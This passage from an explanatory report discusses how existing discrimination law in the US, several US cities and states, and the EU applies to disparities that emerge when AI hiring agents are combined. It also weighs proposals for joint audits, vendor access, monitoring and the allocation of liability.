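- Employers should keep records that show the impact of their procedures by sex, race and ethnic group. Those with many applicants may keep a suitable sample.
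- If an employer has no such records and employs unusually few members of a group in that job, the agencies may infer adverse impact.
- When numbers are too small, an auditor may use a longer period or results from similar use elsewhere.
- Evidence that justifies using a test as a pass–fail screen may not justify using it to rank people.

The Guidelines come closer than most rules to covering an emergent disparity, because they define a selection procedure to include a "combination of measures". Even if both agents pass their separate tests, the employer could therefore have to show that requiring both agents' approval predicts good work, not just that each agent's approval does. The Guidelines don't cover discrimination by age or disability.

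### Federal enforcement since 2025

US agencies once planned to apply these rules to AI. In 2023 the EEOC published *Title VII and AI*, a guide to assessing the adverse impact of automated selection tools, but has since removed it from its website. The Justice Department and other agencies wrote in a *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing law applied to automated systems.

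President Trump reversed that policy in April 2025 with Executive Order 14281. The order told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which argues that the EEOC's interpretation pushes employers to make race-based decisions and that disparate impact should be used only to uncover likely intentional discrimination.

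The opinion would change all three steps of a claim. The claimant would have to prove that the challenged practice caused the gap, rather than "external factors or other employer practices". The employer would need only a reasonable business purpose. The claimant would then have to identify an alternative that is equally effective, taking cost into account.

The first change would make emergent disparity especially hard to challenge, because the company could blame the second agent's gap on the first, whichever order they ran in. The Office of Legal Counsel's practical reason for strict causation is that an employer can't justify a practice until someone identifies it. But the opinion doesn't discuss Congress's exception for elements that nobody can separate.

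The opinion also criticises the Guidelines because they make employers find the component responsible for a gap. When the gap is emergent, finding that component requires rerunning the agents, which the employer and its vendors can do but an applicant can't. A court may give claimants access to the agents if they get past the early stages of a lawsuit, but under the opinion their initial complaint must already contain facts that plausibly show causation.

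The argument about alternatives is open to challenge. The opinion cites *Wards Cove* for the requirement that an alternative be equally effective, but the 1991 act requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. The requirement may still apply, because it came partly from a 1988 opinion that four justices had joined. If it does, the coin toss that sends each applicant to only one agent would probably fail it, since nobody selected that way has passed both checks.

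The opinion does not bind courts or private claimants. In *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advises that employers can still be liable but should expect defendants to use the department's arguments. The opinion does not address age discrimination. Under the opinion, statistics can help to prove intentional discrimination.

The EEOC plans to withdraw its version of the Guidelines. According to *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) in the National Law Review, the agency aimed to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records of impact by race and sex. Neither change would repeal Title VII, and the EEOC said other agencies could still apply the Guidelines. In June 2026, the eCFR still included the Labor Department's copy of the *Uniform Guidelines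 on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978).

The EEOC (2026) has also proposed to end the reports in which employers break down their workforce by job category, sex and race. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the commission's 2–1 vote only began the process and didn't remove the duty to file. Without these reports, researchers would lose one way to notice that a group is missing from a whole industry. The law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September 2026, as part of a general decline.

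The National Law Review advises employers to keep testing, but through their lawyers, so that the results stay confidential. This may encourage candid audits, but applicants, and researchers who want to combine several employers' records, may never see the results.

### Limits on repairs

Title VII also restricts what a company may do after an audit. Employers may not adjust test scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out several repairs from the fairness literature when the groups are defined by one of these characteristics:

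| Repair | Problem under Title VII |
|---|---|
| Lower agent B's threshold for group Y | A different cutoff |
| Interview everyone from Y but only those from X who passed | Disregards test results for one group |
| Use a lottery to turn away some of X's passes | Alters test results for one group |
| Give only group Y extra tests | Treats applicants differently by group |

Dropping agent A, or tossing a coin to send each applicant to one agent, applies the same rule to everyone. This carries less legal risk, but the Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The company should therefore record the job-related evidence for the change, for example that unbroken careers don't predict good work.

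The timing of the change also matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that, to do this, the city needed a strong basis in evidence for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court accepted that an employer may consider how to design a fair test before anyone takes it. An employer is therefore safer testing the agents together on a reference population before launch than changing the results after real applicants have competed.

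### Lawsuits against vendors

Title VII applies to the conduct of a respondent, usually one employer. If several employers all reject the same people from group Y, but none has a gap in selection rates between groups, those people have no obvious employer to sue. A vendor shared by the employers could be a single defendant.

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing this possibility. The plaintiff, who sued in California in 2023, alleges that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports the plaintiff's claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. In 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age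 claim, treating the alleged use of Workday's recommendation system as a common policy.

Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that in June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the claims. Lin also held that California law could cover screening for jobs outside the state if the alleged discrimination originated in Workday's California operations. None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminates.

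Even if vendors can be liable, a claimant must identify the practice being challenged. When a vendor uses the same model for every client, the common practice is obvious. Pymetrics had many models that reused the same game results, so a claimant might do better to challenge the reuse of those results than any one model. The claimant would still have to show that the reuse disadvantaged a protected group, because systemic rejection alone isn't unlawful.

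Title VII forbids job advertisements that indicate a preference for one sex or race, but a neutral advertisement indicates no preference even if it reaches fewer women because the employer loses auctions to show it to them. A household-goods advertiser that outbids the employer isn't making an employment decision. An applicant could challenge the employer's choice to recruit through the platform that runs the auctions, although the employer would reply that other companies' bids caused the gap.

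### City and state rules

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of each automated hiring tool within the year before its use. The employer must publish a summary and give candidates ten business days' notice. This law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

The city's definition of a covered tool is poorly suited to interacting agents. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Because agents A and B have equal weight, the company could argue that neither is covered, even though it relies only on their combined output.

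If the law does cover both agents, Agent A will appear fair whichever data the auditor uses. B's ratio will be 0.375 with the company's records and 1.00 with test data from the full pool. Data pooled from B's other clients could give almost any ratio, since those clients may use different screens before B.

Compliance also appears to have been poor. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law or has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. Mills reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, and that the city began proactive investigations and issued its first substantial fines in 2026.

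California's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. They apply existing discrimination law to systems that make or assist a decision, and they require employers to keep the related data for four years. They don't require a bias test, but a court can consider whether the employer did one, how good it was and how the employer responded to the results. An employer that only tested each agent separately could therefore have a weaker defence than one that also tested them together. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that legislators were considering further testing duties.

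Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating, and has required them to notify workers and applicants when they use it. The law doesn't require an audit. Because it prohibits discriminatory effects, it could apply to discrimination whether it comes from one agent or from two together.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, was broader than either. It covered systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters, and it required the organisations using them to complete yearly impact assessments. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 while they debated changes, so an auditor must check which version now applies.

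State law has become more important as federal enforcement has declined. Mills reports that in September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states issued joint guidance that disparate-impact liability remains valid under federal and state law.

### European equality law

EU equality directives prohibit indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify the measure by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Separate directives cover race, sex, and a group of characteristics that includes age, disability and religion. All of these characteristics are protected in employment, and some are also protected in other areas.

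A rule that applicants must pass both agents could be a provision or criterion in its own right. Unlike the American statute, the directives do not require separating a process into elements. The claimant must present facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that none occurred.

In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice considered a pay system that workers couldn't understand. It ruled that if women in a relatively large group earned less than men on average, the employer had to prove that its pay practice didn't discriminate. The same reasoning could help an applicant who knows the overall interview rates but not how the agents work.

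But applicants rarely know those rates. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected applicant who appeared to meet the requirements had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. A court can take into account an employer's refusal to provide any information, but that may not help an applicant who can't show even roughly that the rates differ. Someone rejected by ten employers faces a further difficulty, because each employer can explain only its own decision.

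### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Systems that filter job applications or assess people's creditworthiness are generally high-risk. The EU postponed the duties for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

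The definition of a system doesn't settle where one system ends and another begins. Whether the two hiring agents count as one depends on how the company obtains them. A vendor that sells them together as a tool for choosing interviewees is the provider of the combination and must test it for that purpose. If the company builds agent A and buys agent B, each may be a separate system with its own provider and tests.

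| Article | Main duty | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The provider manages foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and tests the system before sale | A joint test, if use with another agent is foreseeable |
| 10 | The provider examines its data for biases that could lead to discrimination | A check for groups that are missing or poorly represented |
| 25 | Suppliers of components give the provider necessary information and technical access under a written agreement | Access for rerunning a combined system |
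| 26 | The organisation using the system monitors it and keeps the logs under its control | Records from each agent |
| 27 | Some users assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | A description of the wider decision process |
| 72 | The provider monitors the system after sale, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant | A search for gaps that arise only in combination |

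Under Article 25, a user can also become a provider, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying one. Connecting two unmodified agents doesn't clearly count as either. An employer could therefore create an emergent disparity without taking on a provider's duty to test the combination.

Article 26 may cover part of this gap. An organisation that controls a system's input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The employer decides that B will see only the applicants A passes. If B's provider tested it on a general pool of applicants, an auditor could ask whether the group A passes is representative enough. But the article doesn't require the employer to run B on the applicants A rejected, the test that would reveal the cause.

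The assessment under Article 27 must describe the process in which the organisation will use the system, so it covers more than the software. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. A municipal employment service such as Barcelona Activa would probably have to complete an assessment if it used a high-risk system, but an ordinary private employer would not.

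Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a search for emergent disparity, because it mentions interaction with other AI systems. But one system's provider may know nothing about the others unless the employer shares its records, and the provider can't monitor a human recruiter as it would another AI system. The words "where relevant" may also let a provider decide that the analysis is unnecessary.

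These duties may not cover all the competing advertisers' systems. A system that targets job advertisements can be high-risk, in which case its provider would have to consider discrimination. The provider of the household-goods advertiser's bidding system would normally have no such duty, because that system doesn't make or assist employment decisions. The provider of the job advertiser's system could learn from monitoring that mothers never see the vacancy, but the Act would give it no power to inspect or change the competing bids that cause this.

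## How audit duties could be extended to interacting systems

An employer that connects two separately tested agents can create a disparity that no law clearly requires anyone to look for. Sharma and Molamohammadi observe that regulations give each actor duties, but none that cover the interaction between actors. Researchers have proposed auditing the whole process, opening vendors' systems to more testing, monitoring between audits, retesting after changes, and following the same applicants across firms. All of these cost more than testing one tool at a time, which is sometimes enough.

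### The case for component audits

A vendor can test its tool once and give every client the same report. If employers choose from ten CV screeners and ten interview scorers, 20 component audits cover the market, while joint audits would need to cover 100 pairs. Auditors can easily repeat a component test on a fixed set of applicants. If a tool fails, its owner is clearly responsible for fixing it.

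Component audits can also find serious discrimination, such as the racial gaps at individual pymetrics positions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* first recommends that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position, because grouping similar jobs isn't enough. Across computing and mathematical jobs, Black applicants had an impact ratio of 0.81, just above the warning level, but 8 of the 48 positions had adverse impact.

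Component audits are enough when the auditor knows who will reach each component and tests it on similar people, the components decide independently within each group, and one organisation owns the whole process. Selection rates then multiply across stages, so two stages with selection-rate ratios between groups of 0.95 and 0.92 have a combined ratio of 0.87, and the owner can act on that result.

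To check whether two components are independent, an auditor has to test them jointly on the same people. Some designs avoid the need for this check, such as sending each applicant to only one of two agents by coin toss, or using agents that each pass nearly everyone.

A regulator could exempt such systems from joint audits. The two hiring agents wouldn't qualify for the exemption, because each rejects half of the applicants. Agents that discuss cases wouldn't qualify either, and neither would a stage that compares the remaining candidates with one another.

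### Auditing the whole process

The most direct reform would be to audit the deployed process as a whole. The employer with two agents would have to report who gets an interview, and would see the gap between 40% and 15%. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend system-level audits before deployment and after major updates. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) also advise organisations to test the system rather than its components.

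*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* makes the same case from 600 simulated debates, in which two language-model agents divided hospital resources among eight patients. An agent instructed to put the worst-off patient first met 67% of that patient's clinical needs in its final proposal when its partner had no special instructions, but 59% when its partner was biased. The agent's proposals therefore depended on its partner, which a test of the agent alone would miss.

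The debates are weaker evidence that negotiation produces fair results. The biased partner's final proposal still met only 6% of the worst-off patient's needs, so the outcome would depend on whose proposal the hospital adopted. The main results also don't include first-round scores, so readers can't tell how much the debate changed the scores.

The number of applicants a process audit needs depends on the size of the gap it has to detect. By the usual sample-size calculation, about 50 applicants from each group are enough to detect a gap as large as the one in the hiring example. Detecting a gap between 40% and 30% takes about 350 from each group, which many small firms don't have. Those firms could run their agents on a shared set of reference applicants, although these may not resemble their own applicants.

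The strongest objection to auditing a whole process is that it has no natural boundary. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that defining one is difficult, since agents and the links between them may change during use. An employer could exploit this by choosing a boundary that makes its results look good. The law could prevent that by setting where the audited process starts and ends, for example from when a person applies to when they are offered an interview, but the audit would then miss people who never saw the job advertisement.

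A legal duty would also have to specify which outcome to measure and which groups to compare. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude from their review of 23 studies that evaluation needs human oversight and a precise statement of what fairness should achieve and for whom. They want developers to address fairness throughout development instead of adding it afterwards. A process audit should supplement component tests, not replace them, because the overall results can be fair even when one stage is unfair.

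### What vendors would have to provide

To check whether a gap is emergent, the employer must run agent B on the applicants agent A rejected, and it needs the help of B's vendor to do this. A second reform would require vendors to provide their test results, a log of decisions and a way to rerun the tool.

Sharma and Molamohammadi would also have vendors document how they implement each legal requirement and where their system may fall short. Vendors would log their updates, and both sides would record which version made each decision. At present, the party legally required to correct discrimination and the party technically able to do so may have no obligation to coordinate.

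Access would also help applicants who sue. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that claimants usually have less money, expertise and knowledge of the model than the company, yet bear the burden of proof. A literal reading of the law on less discriminatory alternatives would require them to produce a model that performs as well as the company's and discriminates less. A claimant who could rerun the hiring agents could instead look for a fairer way to combine them, such as changing the thresholds applied to all applicants.

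Vendors can reasonably object that someone with unlimited queries could train a copy of their model. Vendors could keep the model and run the test cases themselves, as pymetrics did for researchers. Audits could also be limited to 1,000 queries each, which would be enough to detect a difference between rates of 40% and 30%. The employer would still have to send personal data about rejected applicants to a vendor that would not otherwise receive it, so the vendor should delete the data after the test.

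A vendor that runs its own test could use a different version from the one its clients use. The auditor can check for this by including some past applications in the test and comparing the answers with the logged decisions, allowing for normal variation between runs. Reid and colleagues suggest that each organisation sign its part of a shared log. Signing commits the organisation to its entries, though it doesn't prove that they are true. Large employers can already demand such terms in their contracts, but small ones have less bargaining power, so they would gain most from a legal duty.

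### Monitoring and retesting

An audit can go out of date even if the employer changes nothing. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines firms that use a language model from an outside provider. These firms are responsible for their systems, but the provider controls the model and can change it. The paper cites an argument that periodic audits don't suit changing systems, and that organisations should check such systems in near real time.

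Continuous monitoring works best for large employers. A small employer that receives 20 applications a month from each group would need two to three months to detect a gap as large as the one in the hiring example, but about a year and a half to detect a gap between rates of 40% and 30%. The provider could change the model several times in that period. Monitoring also requires a steady supply of group data, which many applicants don't provide.

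Another objection is that the employer would be checking its own work. *Auditing a Moving Target* defines an audit as a measurement by someone other than the system's maker, and an employer that connects two agents is the maker of the combined system. An outside auditor could test the monitoring instead. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether human overseers catch them. The auditor could plant a gap in a copy of the employer's records and measure how long the alarm takes to go off.

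Retesting after a change doesn't have to wait for new applicants, because the employer can rerun a fixed reference set whenever it combines or replaces components. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, would go further and require developers to show before deployment that a system stays safe when they rearrange its agents. They describe three failures that tests of single models miss:

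- The result depends mainly on the order in which the agents act.
- Early judgments spread through the system whether or not they are correct.
- The system satisfies fairness metrics but no longer distinguishes good risks from bad ones.

Because of the last failure, a retest should measure accuracy as well as group gaps. Testing every arrangement would be expensive, since even five agents can act in 120 orders. If an employer must retest before changing the order, it has little reason to pay for tests of the 119 it doesn't use.

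A strict retesting rule could also discourage repairs. If replacing a biased CV parser triggered a full audit, a small firm might keep the old one. The regulator could reduce this risk by requiring a full audit only when an update changes more than a set share of decisions. Suppose the employer runs a new version of agent B on the reference set, and decisions change for at most 1% of each group. Each group's interview rate can then change by at most 1 percentage point, and the gap between groups by at most 2. The comparison should always be with the last fully audited version, because many small changes can add up.

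### Records that follow people between employers

None of these duties would reveal that ten employers had all rejected the same person. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* recommends that US agencies look for such patterns and monitor how heavily employers depend on the same vendors. The EEOC's workforce reports, which it has proposed to end, cover companies with at least 100 employees, but they contain only totals, so nobody can use them to follow an applicant across employers. The agencies can also investigate only discrimination based on protected characteristics, and the people whom every employer rejects may not share one.

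The study suggests that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain records from vendors, which already hold many employers' decisions about the same people. If privacy rules prevent even anonymous matching of these records, agencies could use household surveys to track how long people search for work. Longer searches would be a warning sign but wouldn't show that an algorithm caused them. Vendors' market shares are also a poor substitute for matched records, because one vendor's models may produce different decisions about the same person, while different vendors' models may reject the same people.

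Legislators could also give independent researchers a right to access the data. The study's model is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million EU users to give researchers access. A size threshold would exempt small firms, but it would have to be much lower for hiring, since pymetrics screened only 3.4 million people worldwide in four years. Voluntary access is unreliable, and the researchers worry that their own findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data.

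Privacy is the most serious objection. A database of everyone's rejections could become a blacklist if it leaked or employers gained access. Replacing names with codes helps, but someone who knows where and when a person applied might still identify them.

Firms can sometimes cooperate without pooling personal records. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. But group totals aren't enough to measure systemic rejection. Accredited researchers could match each person's results inside a secure system and take out only counts, omitting very small groups.

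### What government guidance covers

The Australian report contains much of the technical advice that a joint audit needs, but very little about discrimination. Gradient Institute wrote it for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it in August 2026. It makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to any action. Its advice depends on who governs the agents:

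| Who governs the agents | Example | Controls an auditor could use |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The employer with two hiring agents | Joint tests in realistic conditions; logs of every step |
| Several organisations under shared rules | Advertisers on one exchange | A shared test environment; signed logs; monitoring of all the agents together |
| Nobody | Agents that meet on the open web | Limits on the organisation's own agents, since most shared infrastructure doesn't exist yet |

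The failures the report analyses do not include gaps in outcomes between groups of people. The two hiring agents could pass its tests, since both follow their instructions and the hand-off works. The report also leaves out harms that build up across society and cannot be traced to a single failure.

An auditor can still adapt the report's methods. For example, the report recommends watching a marketplace for sellers whose prices rise together, and a regulator could similarly watch interview rates by group. The report's privacy controls need more care because they give each agent only the data it needs. This protects applicants, but an auditor must still be able to connect each person's group to the final decision.

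A joint-audit duty might affect few organisations at first. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connected agents by design. Where they did, one agent usually handed a case to the next, as in the hiring example.

The Australian report refers readers to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, for advice on single agents. It cites a playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for stress tests, in which testers deliberately introduce faults. An auditor could test for discrimination this way by giving the agents incomplete CVs and comparing the effect on each group. The UK Information Commissioner's Office has a general framework for auditing AI in the public and private sectors,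 which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* cites as a notable example.

### Who is responsible when no component is at fault

Both hiring agents pass equal shares of X and Y, so neither vendor has an obvious fault to correct. Reid and colleagues call this kind of problem "diffuse causation", in which harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions. They suggest assigning accountability to particular roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive actor. The table shows the consequences of four possible assignments.

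| Who is responsible | Two hiring agents | Two independent advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer | The employer, which can change the rule that joins the agents | The employer advertising the job, which can only change its own campaign |
| The integrator | The employer, or a firm that sold it both agents as one product | The platform that runs the auction |
| The vendors or advertisers jointly | Both vendors, although neither chose the combination | Both advertisers, although one isn't recruiting |
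| A public body | A regulator, if many employers reject the same people | A regulator that sets rules for auctions involving job advertisements |

In the hiring example, the employer is the best party to hold responsible because it decided that applicants must pass both agents, can see who gets an interview, and can change the rule. A small firm that bought the agents as a single product is less able to test them, so the seller should be responsible for the combination. The firm should still be responsible for any thresholds it sets.

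*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a way for courts to divide liability between a vendor and an employer. A court would trace foreseeable risks to the vendor's design choices and ask whether the employer took reasonable care when it adopted the tool. This suits cases where a vendor trained its model on biased data. But the designs of the two hiring agents need not be defective, so the case would depend on whether a careful employer would have tested them together. A law requiring employers to test such agents together would settle that question.

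Making both vendors liable would encourage them to cooperate with reruns. But agent B's vendor would be responsible for any screening tool a client placed before agent B, and might refuse to sell to employers whose other tools it couldn't inspect. A narrower rule would make vendors liable only for false test reports, undisclosed updates and refusal to cooperate.

The advertising case needs a different answer because the employer can't see the household-goods company's bids, and holding that company responsible would force it to consider the effect on job advertisements whenever it advertises its products. The platform, however, sees all the bids and sets the auction rules. It could choose the advertiser by lottery, although that would leave many slots empty. It would also struggle to detect a gap that affects only mothers without collecting data on who has children. An auditor could make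 this less intrusive by recruiting volunteers who report their parental status and record the advertisements they see.

A public body is the best candidate for the audit duty when the harm comes from a whole market. If ten employers with different vendors all reject the same person, each may have a good reason, and holding any one of them responsible for all ten rejections would be arbitrary. A regulator with records matched across employers could find such patterns and require changes from a vendor or platform that many firms share. It would first need a standard for how much systemic rejection is too much, and researchers still disagree about whether shared algorithms leave more people without work.
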